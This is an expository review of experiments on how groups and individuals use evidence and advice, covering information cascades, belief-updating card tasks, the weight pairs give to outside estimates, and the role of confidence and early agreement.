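In an information cascade, people sensibly copy those who went before them and ignore what they know themselves. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt began the experimental study of cascades in 1997 with a simple game. The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) describes the classroom version. An urn holds either two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red, with equal probability. Players take turns to draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back, and announce a guess about which colour is in the majority. Later players hear the earlier guesses but never see the marbles drawn. Each player's marble is a private signal that matches the majority colour two times in three.

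Suppose the first player draws red and guesses red. The second player also draws red and guesses red. The third player draws blue. If the urn is mostly red, the chance of drawing red, red and blue in that order is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. If it is mostly blue, the chance is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/27. The urn is therefore twice as likely to be mostly red, and the third player should guess red while holding a blue marble. (This assumes that a second player who had drawn blue would have guessed blue. If such a player would have tossed a coin, the chance of a mostly red urn falls from 67 to 56 percent, and red is still the better guess.)

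The fourth player learns nothing from the third player's guess, because the third player would have guessed red whatever color they drew. A fourth player who draws blue is in the same position as the third and should also guess red, and so should everyone after that. After two red guesses, there is still a one in five chance that the urn is mostly blue. In that case everyone keeps wrongly guessing red, although most of them have drawn blue.

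A player in a cascade game who sticks with a private signal when other players' choices outweigh it makes much the same mistake as a judge who discounts advice. Fahr and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Who follows the crowd*, build on earlier evidence that individuals give their own signal too much weight compared with other people's choices. They had individuals and small groups play cascade games, and the groups abandoned their private signals more often when it was rational to do so. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in their review *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, add that the groups made fewer mistakes, so they were not simply more inclined to conform.

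*The Nature of Social Learning* (Penczynski, 2016) collected written evidence of what players are thinking in this game. People played in teams of two, and each member proposed a guess and wrote the partner a justification for it. The computer then picked one member's final decision to count for the team, which gave both a reason to be persuasive. Some players ignored the earlier guesses, but the most common approach was to treat every earlier guess as if it revealed the marble that player had drawn. In the marble game this leads to the same guesses as the full calculation. It is also easy to explain, because a player can simply point out, for example, that there are two reds against one blue.

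However, counting guesses makes people too sure of the crowd. After five red guesses, a player with a blue marble who counts them all would put the chance of a mostly red urn at 94 percent, when the right figure is 67 percent. This doesn't matter if everyone's signal is equally good, but it matters a lot to someone with better information. In the experiment in *Fragility of information cascades*, some players had better signals than the rest. They broke only a third of the cascades that their own information contradicted, and only 15 percent when five or more people had already made the same guess. Theory predicted that they would break far more. Dropping one's own signal therefore helps only in some circumstances, and Fahr and Irlenbusch's result is evidence about circumstances in which individuals do it too little.

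### Revising a belief after seeing a card

Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, left out the other players and tested how people revise a belief after a single piece of evidence. Participants saw a screen with six face-down cards on the left and six on the right. The computer had chosen one of two equally likely states, Up or Down. In Up, the left side had four black cards and two white, and the right side had six black. In Down, the left side had two black cards and four white, and the right side had six white.

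In the main version, participants turned over one card on the left, saw its colour and put it back. They then learned which colour would pay and drew a second card from the side of their choice, with the state unchanged. They earned 30 cents if the second card had the paying colour.

If black pays and the first card was black, the chance that the state is Up is now 2/3. The right side then wins with probability 6/9 and the left side with probability 5/9 (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), so the participant should switch to the right. If black pays and the first card was white, the left side wins with probability 4/9 and the right side with probability 3/9, so the participant should stay on the left. Because the prize is the same on both sides, the side more likely to win is the better choice whatever the participant's attitude to risk, and Charness and colleagues count choosing the other side as an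 error.

| Decision maker | Number | Errors when the first card had the paying colour | Errors when it did not | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 57 | 18.8% | 39.9% | 29.4% |
| Pairs | 30 | 15.4% | 32.6% | 24.3% |
| Groups of three | 21 | 7.5% | 10.8% | 9.2% |

The difference between individuals and pairs was not statistically significant. Groups of three did significantly better than both, and the median group of three made one error in 30 rounds.

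Charness and colleagues asked whether "truth wins" could explain this, meaning that one member who knows the answer always convinces the rest. A group could then be wrong only when none of its members understood the problem. From the error rates of individuals and pairs, they calculated that about 17 percent of people understood it and that the rest were wrong about 36 percent of the time. Groups of three should then have been wrong in 20 percent of rounds. They were actually wrong less than half as often, so talking seems to have helped even when nobody in the group started out with the answer.

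Majority voting cannot explain the result either. Based on the individual error rates, three people who chose separately and then took a majority vote would be wrong about 9 percent of the time after a card of the paying colour and 35 percent of the time after a card of the other colour. The real groups did about as well as this in the first case and far better in the second, where individuals made more mistakes.

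The experiment avoids the difficulty that divided Minson and Mueller from their critics. Everyone in a group of three sees the same single card, so the group has no more information than an individual, and the best choice is the same for both. Nobody has to work out how many opinions the group's answer contains. But this is only indirect evidence about advice, because people don't have to judge a card's competence as they would an adviser's. The group advantage is also smallest for pairs, the size that nearly all the advice experiments use. If three people reason much better than two, those experiments may make committees look worse at taking advice than they are.

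### How general the advantage is

Groups also do better on some well-known reasoning puzzles. In the Linda problem, participants read about an outspoken philosophy graduate and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) reports an early result that 85 percent of individuals chose the second option, and that the error rate drops in groups of two and three.

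Kugler and colleagues list several more advantages of groups. Groups showed less hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that one would have predicted an outcome. In a study by Sniezek and Henry, group discussion reduced overconfidence by 24 percent. This can be consistent with the confidence of Minson and Mueller's pairs, because overconfidence is confidence relative to accuracy, and a group can be more confident but less overconfident if its answers improve enough. In Blinder and Morgan's simulation of a central bank's interest-rate decisions, groups did better than individuals and took no longer to decide.

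The advantage disappears or reverses in other settings. *Suggested further reading*, a list that accompanies Charness and Sutter's 2012 article, includes two studies that found no systematic difference in how closely groups and individuals followed expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice between gambles. Groups in auctions overbid about as much as individuals did. Kugler and colleagues cite a comparison of mutual funds in which team-run funds performed no differently from those with one manager.

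Two of the failures in their review involve decisions that committees make. Slaughter, Bagger and Li had participants choose between job candidates, and adding a clearly inferior candidate swayed groups more than it swayed individuals. Whyte described failing projects that had already used a lot of money, and groups were more likely than individuals to commit more to them. Both experiments used hypothetical scenarios. Whyte's result is particularly hard to reconcile with the view that groups use evidence well, since the evidence was bad news about a course already chosen.

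Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, repeated part of the earlier work and separated the effect of discussion from the effect of the voting rule. In one task, which resembled that of Charness and colleagues, one option was better whatever the participant's tastes but did not look better. Groups made fewer errors than individuals on this task, and both discussion and voting contributed. The other tasks were versions of the Allais paradox, in which many people choose between gambles in a way that expected utility theory rules out. Groups departed from the theory more than individuals did, and discussion had almost no effect. A participant who understands the first task can show the others their mistake, whereas in the Allais tasks someone can hear the theory explained and reasonably still prefer the same gamble.

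### Why the advice results can also be true

Kugler and colleagues divide tasks into intellective ones, which have a clear standard for scoring the answer afterwards, and judgmental ones, which have none. The estimation questions in the advice experiments are intellective, since anybody can look up how many members of Congress are Catholic. But they lack demonstrability, which is how readily group members recognise the right answer once someone says it. A player in the marble game can show a partner why two reds outweigh one blue, but a pair member who knows the figure for Congress can only assert it, and a member who is guessing may sound just as sure.

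The two kinds of experiment also differ in what people know about the outside source. Players in the marble game know that every earlier player drew from the same urn and that each marble indicates the right answer two times in three. They may doubt that the others reasoned well, but they know how reliable each draw is. A pair reading a stranger's estimate usually doesn't know how reliable it is and can't find out by discussing it. They may judge the adviser by whether the estimate looks sensible, which mostly means whether it is close to their own.

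So groups could be better than individuals at working out what evidence of known quality implies and still give a stranger's estimate too little weight. The case for averaging is demonstrable, so a member who knew it could explain it to the other, but Larrick and Soll found that many people don't know it. If as few people understood averaging as understood the card problem, about two thirds of pairs would have no member who could explain it.

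The timing of the outside evidence might also explain some or all of the contrast. Pairs in the advice experiments agree on an answer before they see the advice, whereas the marble and card players see the outside evidence before they commit to anything. Comparing experiments that differ in so many ways cannot separate the explanations. A cleaner test would give groups and individuals the same estimation questions and tell half of each exactly how accurate the adviser had been in the past. If demonstrability and known reliability explain the contrast, groups should lose less accuracy from discounting advice when they have the adviser's record.

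### Which kind of question committees face

Most of the questions committees face probably resemble the estimation tasks more than the marble game. A board taking a bank's advice on a takeover cannot check the answer before it votes, and often cannot for years afterwards. It rarely knows how often the bank has been right about similar deals, and the bank may earn a fee if the deal goes through. The same problems arise in choosing a chief executive or deciding whether a foreign government is bluffing. Some of these questions, such as what level of risk a firm should accept, have no correct answer even in hindsight.

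Some parts of these decisions have demonstrable answers, though. If the bank's valuation counts a cost twice, one director can point to the line and the others will see it. A medical panel that knows a test's error rates can work out what a positive result implies, which is another form of the card problem. The economists' results give a reason to expect a committee of three or more to do better than a single decision maker on such points.

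This classification is a judgment from examples, and only a count of real agendas would show how often each kind of question comes up. It is firmest for one-off strategic decisions and weakest for technical committees that see the same type of case every week, such as loan committees, because they can learn how reliable their sources are. Groups can also do well on questions whose answers nobody can demonstrate. Kugler and colleagues cite a large field study of bets on when the ice would break up in Alaska each year, a date nobody could have proved in advance. Groups' bets were closer to the actual date than individuals' bets, but the study did not test how groups would have used an outsider's estimate.

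## Whether groups' resistance to advice tracks their accuracy

Pairs might give advice little weight because they can tell that their own answers are good, or they might do so regardless of how good their answers are. In 2019, Schultze and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in three experiments with 303 pairs and 194 individuals. They varied how much more accurate pairs were likely to be than individuals. If pairs judge their own answers well, they should resist advice when they have an advantage in accuracy and take as much of it as individuals do when they have none.

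### Study 1: questions with more and less shared bias

Study 1 reused Minson and Mueller's nine percentage questions and their four combinations of judge and adviser, with only dependent pairs. Schultze and colleagues added six questions whose answers have no upper limit, such as the population of Hamburg, which they chose by pretesting a larger pool on other people. On three of the six, people guessed too high about as often as too low, so two people's errors should often cancel. On the other three, almost everyone erred in the same direction, so a second person should add little.

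When the researchers paired individuals' first estimates at random, the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth 49 percent of the time on the questions with little shared bias, 9 percent on the percentage questions, and 1 percent on the questions with strong shared bias.

| Questions | Error, individuals | Error, pairs | Weight of advice, individuals | Weight of advice, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
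| Nine percentage questions | 15.8 points | 15.8 points | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Three with little shared bias | 56% | 32% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Three with strong shared bias | 282% | 191% | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The errors are for the first estimates, made before any advice. Over all fifteen questions, individuals gave advice a weight of 0.36 and pairs gave it a weight of 0.23, so Minson and Mueller's main result held up. Judges also gave a pair's advice no more weight than one person's, as in the 2012 experiment.

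The clearest evidence comes from the percentage questions, on which pairs were no more accurate than individuals yet gave advice about a third less weight. On the questions with little shared bias, pairs' errors were little more than half as large as individuals', so it made sense for them to give advice less weight. The difference in weight was similar in both cases.

On questions with strong shared bias, Schultze and colleagues expected pairs to do no better than individuals, but the pairs' errors were about a third smaller. The difference was barely significant (p = .045), and individuals' errors on these questions varied widely. An earlier paper by the same research group, *How Much Group is Necessary?* (Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2017), may explain the result. It found that on questions with a shared bias, groups gave some members' estimates more weight than others, and that this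 helped beyond what the members learned from each other. If a pair can tell which member's estimate is closer, it can beat the average of the two even when both err in the same direction.

Pairs in Study 1 may also have had some sense of where they did well. They were more confident than individuals on all three kinds of question, but the gap was about twice as large on the questions with little shared bias (0.55 on the five-point scale, against 0.28 and 0.25). The gap in the weight of advice was also largest on those questions, at 17 points against 12 on the others, though that difference could easily be chance. Even if pairs did have some sense of their own accuracy, they still gave advice less weight than individuals did on the percentage questions.

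### Studies 2 and 3: pairs that write their estimates down first

After changing the questions in Study 1, Schultze and colleagues changed how the pairs worked in Study 2. They compared 50 individuals, 50 dependent pairs and 50 independent pairs. Members of the independent pairs each wrote down an estimate for every question before they talked. The advice came from 50 people who had answered alone in Study 1. Each of them advised one individual, one dependent pair and one independent pair, so all three conditions received the same advice.

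Study 3 repeated this design and added new questions to the nine percentages, such as the diameter of the earth and the speed of sound in air. Most people are roughly right about these, but a few are wildly wrong. Earlier research suggested that talking helps people catch wild guesses, so the researchers hoped pairs would be more accurate than two separate opinions, which would justify giving advice even less weight than equal counting recommends.

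The average weights of advice were as follows.

| Judge | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Dependent pairs | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Independent pairs | | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Both kinds of pair gave advice less weight than individuals did in every study, and the two kinds never differed significantly from each other. They were also almost equally confident.

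Accuracy was less regular. These are the average errors of the first estimates on the nine percentage questions, in percentage points.

| Judge | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 15.83 | 17.08 | 15.82 | 16.15 |
| Dependent pairs | 15.81 | 15.18 | 14.28 | 15.28 |
| Independent pairs | | 15.34 | 13.05 | 14.19 |

In Study 2, pairs that talked first were as accurate on these questions as pairs that wrote first, so the study could not test whether the more accurate kind of pair gave advice less weight. Schultze and colleagues suspected that the equal accuracy was due to chance and ran Study 3 partly to check. In Study 3, as predicted, the pairs that wrote first were the most accurate, followed by the pairs that talked first and then individuals.

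But in Study 3, the questions that invite wild guesses did not give pairs the intended advantage. All three kinds of judge were about equally accurate on them (p = .83), so the study could not show how pairs treat advice when they are better than two separate opinions. Pairs again gave advice less weight than individuals did, although they again had no advantage in accuracy.

### How strong the evidence of insensitivity is

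Schultze and colleagues put most emphasis on Study 3's comparison of two kinds of pair, in which independent pairs were more accurate than dependent pairs but gave advice about the same weight. This is a weaker test than it seems, because the expected difference in weight is small. If error variance is proportional to the square of the average error, the best weight under the formula V/(V + A) is about 45 percent for dependent pairs and about 40 percent for independent pairs. People usually give advice only about 60 percent of the weight it deserves, so pairs that respond correctly to their own accuracy should differ by only about 3 percentage points, or perhaps 6 if pairs and advisers share much of their error.

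The actual difference was 2 points in the right direction, with a standard error of about 2. It is also an average over nine questions on which neither kind of pair was more accurate. The result is therefore consistent both with pairs ignoring their own accuracy and with pairs responding to it about as much as they should.

The comparison with individuals is much better evidence. On the percentage questions in Study 1 and the new questions in Study 3, pairs were no more accurate than individuals, so they should have given advice the same weight. They gave it substantially less, and the 12-point gap is hard to attribute to sampling error.

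### Why each side of the 2013 exchange was partly right

In their 2013 letter, Schultze and colleagues had argued that a pair should treat its answer as two opinions, and Minson and Mueller had replied that a pair should give advice as much weight as an individual does. Schultze and colleagues conclude from the pooled errors that "the truth lies in between." Dependent pairs, which started by talking, beat individuals by 0.87 points, less than half the 1.96-point advantage of independent pairs, which started by writing. Dependent pairs should therefore give advice a little less weight than individuals do, but more than independent pairs do.

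Applied to the pooled errors, the same rough formula gives a best weight on advice of 50 percent for individuals, 47 percent for dependent pairs and 44 percent for independent pairs, if the adviser's errors are unrelated to the judge's. If judge and adviser share a bias as large as the one Schultze and colleagues measured on these questions, the weights for pairs fall to about 45 and 37 percent. Counting each person's opinion equally would give a pair's adviser a weight of 33 percent. On the percentage questions, then, Minson and Mueller were nearly right about pairs that start by talking, while independent pairs' accuracy justified some but not all of their extra resistance. On the questions with little shared bias, where pairs were far more accurate than individuals, Schultze and colleagues' original position is better supported.

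### Two heads are better than one

Schultze and colleagues explain the results with three assumptions. The first is that pairs believe two people judge better than one, so they value an outside opinion less than one person would. The second is that pairs cannot tell when their members' opinions overlap, so they hold this belief even when the second member has added nothing. The third is that individuals' ordinary reluctance to take advice carries over to pairs unchanged.

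Pairs understandably fail to notice overlap, since a pair that knew it was underestimating the population of Hamburg would raise its estimate. Anchoring is just as hard for members to notice, because someone who has drifted towards the first number mentioned usually feels persuaded. The participants also got no feedback on their first estimates before revising them, so nothing in the procedure could have corrected a mistaken belief that two people judge better than one.

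On this account, pairs are no more closed to outsiders than individuals are, but they make the additional mistake of overlooking what their members have in common. Schultze and colleagues therefore suggest remedies for shared bias and anchoring, such as appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging answer. They think groups might even use advice better than individuals do if such methods work.

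If pairs resist advice because they believe their answer is better, their confidence ratings should account for most of the gap. In the pooled data, they accounted for only about 10 percent of it, and the confidence interval for that share barely excluded zero. Pairs were more confident in all three studies, but adjusting for confidence reduced the gap only from 13 points to 11 in Study 1, and the reductions in Studies 2 and 3 were not statistically significant. The ratings used a five-point scale, a crude measure that would understate the role of confidence.

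### The two-thirds regularity

If every opinion counts equally, a pair gives advice two thirds of the weight an individual does. The ratio is the same if pairs and individuals discount advice to the same degree. Schultze and colleagues tested this prediction in each study by multiplying the individuals' average weight by two thirds and checking whether the pairs' average differed from the result.

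| | Individuals | Prediction for pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Study 2 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Study 3 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

(The averages in this test differ by a point or two from those in the earlier table, presumably because of how the researchers averaged over questions.)

None of the differences was significant. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the three studies, the data were about 7.5, 4.6 and 3 times as probable if the prediction was exactly right as if the true value was something else. Across all three studies, pairs' weights were 0.04 percentage points below the prediction, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 points on either side.

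That is very close, but the test uses the individuals' average as if it were exact, when it is an estimate from 194 people. Allowing for this, the true ratio could be from about 0.6 to a little over 0.7. The average gap is therefore well established, at least for students answering questions like these.

Pairs could arrive at the right ratio by accident, so it does not show that they understand the value of a second opinion. If individuals' weights were spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, their average would be 0.3. If each pair then moved only as far as its more reluctant member would go, pairs would give advice an average weight of 0.2, which is two thirds of 0.3, without anyone thinking about how many opinions the pair's answer contains. Real weights are not spread so evenly, so this rule need not give exactly two thirds.

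Schultze and colleagues propose, for another purpose, an experiment that could help here. They would measure how much weight each person gives advice when alone, then use the average of a pair's two members to predict the weight the pair gives it. Suppose both members of one pair would give advice a weight of 0.3 when alone, while in another pair one member would give it 0 and the other 0.6. On Schultze and colleagues' account, both pairs should give it a weight of about 0.2. If the more reluctant member decides, the first pair should give it 0.3 and the second 0.

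### Larger groups

Schultze and colleagues extend their account to a group of N people who hear from one adviser:

```
group's weight = 1/(N + 1) × (individual's weight / 0.50)
```

The first part is the weight the adviser would get if every opinion counted equally. The second part is the share of the deserved weight that individuals give. If individuals give 0.30 where 0.50 would be best, that share is 0.6. A pair should then give 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.20, a group of three 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.15, and a group of seven 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.075. If the advice were 20 points from the first estimate, an individual would move 6 points and a group of seven would move 1.5.

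Whether that would be a serious mistake depends on how much the members' errors overlap. The last two columns below show the best weight to give an adviser who is as accurate as each member and whose errors are unrelated to theirs.

| Group size | Predicted weight | Best weight, members' errors unrelated | Best weight, error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
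| 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.36 |

If the members' errors are unrelated, the committee of seven gives advice only 5 percentage points less weight than it should and loses almost no accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the shortfall is 29 points and the committee's error variance is about 36 percent higher than it would be with the best weighting, compared with 16 percent for an individual. So if the account is right, overlooking shared error matters little for a pair but a lot for a committee of like-minded people.

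Nobody has tested the formula on groups of more than two. Schultze and colleagues say it needs such a test and note that larger groups, unlike pairs, can have majorities and minorities. *Advice taking by groups* (Larson, Tindale and Yoon, 2020) also used two-person teams. The formula doesn't account for a group of three in which one member who wants to follow the advice is outnumbered by two who don't, or in which the adviser may tip the balance between two members who disagree.

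### When discussion makes a group's answer better

How much weight a group should give advice depends on how accurate its first answer is, and therefore on how discussion affects accuracy. The usual benchmark is the average of the members' separate estimates, which requires no discussion.

In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, Minson and colleagues found that how well discussion compares with averaging depends on the kind of question and on whether people write their estimates first. When answers could vary widely, discussion beat averaging because it helped people avoid or discard huge errors. When the range had natural limits, as with percentages, discussion after independent estimates did about as well as averaging. Discussion without independent estimates did worse on both kinds of question because people considered a narrower range of answers. In the three 2019 experiments taken together,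 dependent pairs also did worse than independent pairs on the percentage questions. But in Study 3 neither kind of pair beat individuals on questions with wide ranges, so how reliably pairs catch wild guesses remains uncertain.

Discussion can also make each member a better judge. In experiments from 2012, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people's own estimates became much more accurate after they worked in a group. Once the researchers accounted for this learning, the groups' joint answers were no better than the average of their members' estimates. Stern and colleagues later found that a single discussion produced about as much lasting improvement as continuous group work.

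In larger groups, the danger is that one person steers the discussion. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue that the outcome then depends on how many members start out on the same side of the group's average as the truth. Suppose five people estimate 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150, an average of 50. If the truth is 35, four of the five are on the same side of the average as the truth, so whoever dominates will probably pull the group towards it. If the truth is 60, only one is, so a dominant member will probably pull the group away.

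In one experiment, online groups of 20 strangers had three minutes to discuss a question in a chatroom. Discussion improved the average estimate in 69 percent of the groups where most members started on the right side and in 40 percent of those where most did not. The figures in older data were 66 and 36 percent. Groups also tended to improve when their most talkative member started on the right side, but talkative members were hardly more accurate than the others. When people only exchanged numbers, the starting estimates mattered much less.

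This mechanism cannot systematically help or harm a pair. Two people who disagree are always on opposite sides of their average, so exactly one of them is on the same side as the truth. Experiments on pairs therefore miss one of the main ways discussion makes larger committees better or worse. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026), a theoretical paper with computer simulations, also finds that the effect of deliberation on group decisions depends on how the evidence is initially spread among members.

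Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, give the most favourable evidence for discussion. They asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of the same 20 people's first estimates, and had 49 percent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates.

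However, a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first estimates. The benefit appeared only when the researchers combined the answers of several groups. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so the groups' errors could cancel out more when combined. A committee could gain in the same way from hearing another committee's conclusion if it gives that conclusion enough weight. The judges in Study 1, who gave a pair's advice no more weight than one person's, would have missed much of the benefit.

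Groups may do best when they work out an answer instead of bargaining over numbers. In a follow-up to Navajas and colleagues' work, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues taught some groups to break a question into parts, for example by estimating how many storeys a tower has and how high each one is. According to Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, these groups were more accurate than groups told to share their initial estimates, although the effect was modest (a standardised difference of 0.26) and each condition had only 30 groups. People who used the method alone did not get the same benefit. Group members can check a claim about the height of one storey more easily than a claim about the whole tower, which fits the economists' finding that groups do well when members can demonstrate that an answer is right.

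*Extending Evidence on Structured Group Decision-Making*, by Eck, Schulz-Hardt and Schultze-Gerlach, describes a 2021 finding by Keck and Tang that groups may estimate better when one member is responsible for the answer than when they must reach consensus. Eck and colleagues designed a replication to find out whether this is because the members learn more from each other or because the responsible member gives better members more weight.

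### Limits of the 2019 experiments

The judges in all three studies saw only a number and could not ask the adviser where it came from. Schultze and colleagues think that pairs might be better than individuals at asking revealing questions. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to tango*, found that people who asked their partner about the basis of an estimate yielded more, and gained more accuracy, than people who explained their own. A committee that questions its adviser instead of presenting its own view might gain in the same way, but an outside adviser is not a partner in the decision, and the 2019 experiments cannot show whether the result carries over.

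The results are also averages, which can hide very different habits. A pair that always moves a fifth of the way toward the advice benefits somewhat from most good advice, while a pair that usually refuses to move may miss an important warning. The two-thirds rule predicts the average of many pairs well, but it is little help in predicting what a particular pair will do with a particular piece of advice.

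## Whether confidence or early agreement makes groups resist advice

The pairs in the 2012 and 2019 experiments talked and agreed on an answer before they saw any advice. Either step could have made them resist the advice. Talking may raise people's confidence, and confident judges have less reason to listen. Agreeing may instead make a pair think it has finished before it sees the advice. The difference matters to a committee because hearing the adviser sooner would avoid early agreement but might do little about confidence.

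### Why talking raises confidence

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, ran three studies in which people talked to others and then made a final decision alone. Some tasks were predictions about sport, and others were scenarios from earlier research on groups and risk, in which people decide how big a gamble to accept.

Talking made people more confident on both kinds of task, but it did not make their sports predictions more accurate. It also did not improve their calibration (how well their confidence matched how often they were right) or their ability to tell their right predictions from their wrong ones.

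Heath and Gonzalez suggest that conversation makes people more confident mainly by making them explain their choices, which makes those choices seem better founded. In their third study, people became more confident after building a case for their position alone. Heath and Gonzalez reasoned that if people were instead gaining confidence by learning something, they would also react to bad news by changing their choice or at least becoming less sure of it. Participants showed little sign of this, and even those whose conversation partners all disagreed with them often failed to respond.

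The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and participants gave their final answers as individuals. The studies therefore support the claim that discussion raises confidence without improving judgment, but not the claim that this confidence makes groups listen less to advisers.

Agreement is another source of confidence in groups. Rothmund and colleagues (2011) describe a rule of thumb, "consensus implies correctness", by which people judge an option to be better because many others prefer it. They argue that people become surer of their choice when they learn that fellow members agree, and that this confidence leads them to process information in a way that favours that choice. If this is right, the two explanations overlap, because early agreement makes groups resist advice partly by raising their confidence.

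### Whether groups know when they are right

A group's extra confidence does no harm if its judgments are accurate enough to justify it, but the evidence on whether groups are better calibrated than individuals is mixed and mostly indirect. Discussion reduced overconfidence in Sniezek and Henry's study, whereas Heath and Gonzalez found no improvement in calibration, perhaps because their participants made their final decisions alone.

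Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why*, offers a reason to expect mixed results. An earlier study had found that two people did better than one on a visual task if they could talk freely, presumably because they told each other how sure they were. Koriat got the same benefit without conversation by pairing people who had worked separately and taking the more confident person's answer on each trial. But he argues that confidence reflects how widely others share an answer, not how accurate it is. The popular answer is usually right. On a question that misleads most people, such as one based on a visual illusion, the more confident person will tend to be the one who is wrong.

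A group's confidence is probably least trustworthy when its members share a misconception. Minson, Liberman and Ross found that long-term dance partners both tended to overestimate the scores for their own performances, and that working together did not make their estimates more accurate.

The confidence ratings that Schultze and colleagues collected in 2019 suggest that pairs have only a rough sense of their own accuracy. In Study 3, pairs were more accurate than individuals on the percentage questions but not on the new ones, yet the gap in confidence between pairs and individuals did not differ reliably between the two sets. Dependent pairs were also as confident as independent pairs, which were more accurate. In Study 1, however, pairs' lead in confidence over individuals was wider on the questions with little shared bias, so perhaps pairs notice large advantages in accuracy and miss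 small ones.

### How much of the resistance confidence explains

Confidence ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the gap between pairs and individuals in the pooled 2019 data, and the crude rating scale is unlikely to be the only reason the share was so small. If half of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences in confidence, confidence would explain roughly a fifth of the gap. For it to explain the whole gap, only about a tenth of the variation could be real, which is hard to believe because the ratings were averaged over fifteen or more questions.

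Differences between the question types in Study 1 give another rough estimate of how much confidence matters. Individuals had an average confidence of 2.70 and a weight of advice of 0.34 on the percentage questions, compared with about 2.3 and 0.40 on the others. So a drop of 0.4 points in confidence went with a rise of about 0.055 in weight. Pairs were 0.33 points more confident than individuals, so at the same rate their weight should have been about 0.04 lower, but it was 0.13 lower. The questions differed in other ways too, so this estimate may overstate the effect of confidence, yet it still leaves about two thirds of the gap between pairs and individuals unexplained.

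The ratings may also have measured the wrong kind of confidence. Judges rated how sure they were that their own estimate was close to the truth, but their use of advice should depend on how good they think their estimate is compared with the adviser's. Two people can know that their guess at the population of Hamburg is rough and still think it is better than a stranger's. The experimenters could have tested this by asking judges to rate both estimates.

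If misplaced confidence were the main problem, telling people how accurate they have been should help. Minson, Liberman and Ross tried this with pairs whose members were weighing each other's estimates. The feedback did not lead them to give their partner's later estimates more weight, and it did not make them more accurate.

### What happens when a group hears advice before it agrees

Larson and colleagues directly tested the effect of early agreement. Individuals and two-person teams received advice on 15 general-knowledge questions with percentage answers. The experimenters required half of the teams to agree on an estimate before the advice arrived and prevented the other half from doing so.

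Larson and colleagues tested five hypotheses. The main one was that teams would discount advice more than individuals do if the members had already agreed, and less if they had not agreed and had started with rather different opinions. They also predicted that judges would discount a group's advice less than an individual's.

The results supported most of the five hypotheses. The abstract omits which ones failed and how much weight advice received in each condition, so the size of the effect is unclear. Larson and colleagues attribute their results to motivated cognitive closure, the wish to settle a question with a definite answer, which they think groups develop when they seek agreement before hearing advice. That explanation would make little sense unless the teams that agreed first had resisted advice more, so this prediction presumably held. The prediction about advice from groups is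 more likely to have failed, because judges gave a pair's advice no more weight than one person's in both the 2012 experiment and Study 1 of 2019.

In Schultze and colleagues' account, pairs count themselves as two opinions, so a pair should give an adviser about two thirds of the weight an individual does, whether or not its members have agreed. If pairs that still disagreed did listen more than individuals, that would be a problem for this account and would suggest that pairs resist advice because they have agreed, not because there are two of them. But the closure explanation does not predict how much less weight a pair should give, so it leaves unexplained why the ratio was so close to two thirds in three experiments.

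Weight of advice is also hard to measure in a team that has not yet agreed. The formula needs a first estimate from the team, and the natural substitute is the average of the members' separate estimates. Suppose the members say 30 and 50, the adviser says 60, and the team ignores the adviser. Depending on who persuades whom, the team might end at 30, 40 or 50. Measured from the average of 40, these answers score −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If researchers set negative scores to 0, as is usual, the three scores average 0.17, even though the team gave the advice no weight. The distortion grows as the members' opinions move apart, so it would be worst in the teams that Larson and colleagues expected to be most open. If they measured weight this way, they would have needed a comparison with teams that received no advice.

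Two later results bear on early agreement, but neither settles the matter. *Epistemic motivation facilitates advice seeking and utilization by groups* (Yoon, Larson and colleagues, 2023) links the use of advice to epistemic motivation, the wish to understand a question thoroughly. That is close to the opposite of the wish for closure, so the finding fits the closure explanation. In the football experiment of *The benefits of advice utilization from outgroups*, pairs used a fan's forecast as much as individuals did, contrary to the earlier findings. If the pairs heard that forecast before agreeing on their own, this would be further evidence against early agreement, but the abstract does not mention the order. The pairs were also fans with a favourite in the game, so any difference in order would not be the only way they differed from the students who estimated percentages.

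### Whether groups that agree look for support

Every judge in these studies received the advice, but a committee often has to decide what advice to ask for, and agreement affects that decision too.

In *Biased information search in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues (2000) had groups make a preliminary decision and then offered them more information. In one task of this kind, groups chose which of two countries to invest in. They then saw the main thesis of each additional item, such as an expert's evaluation, which made it clear whether the item supported their decision, and could ask for the items they wanted.

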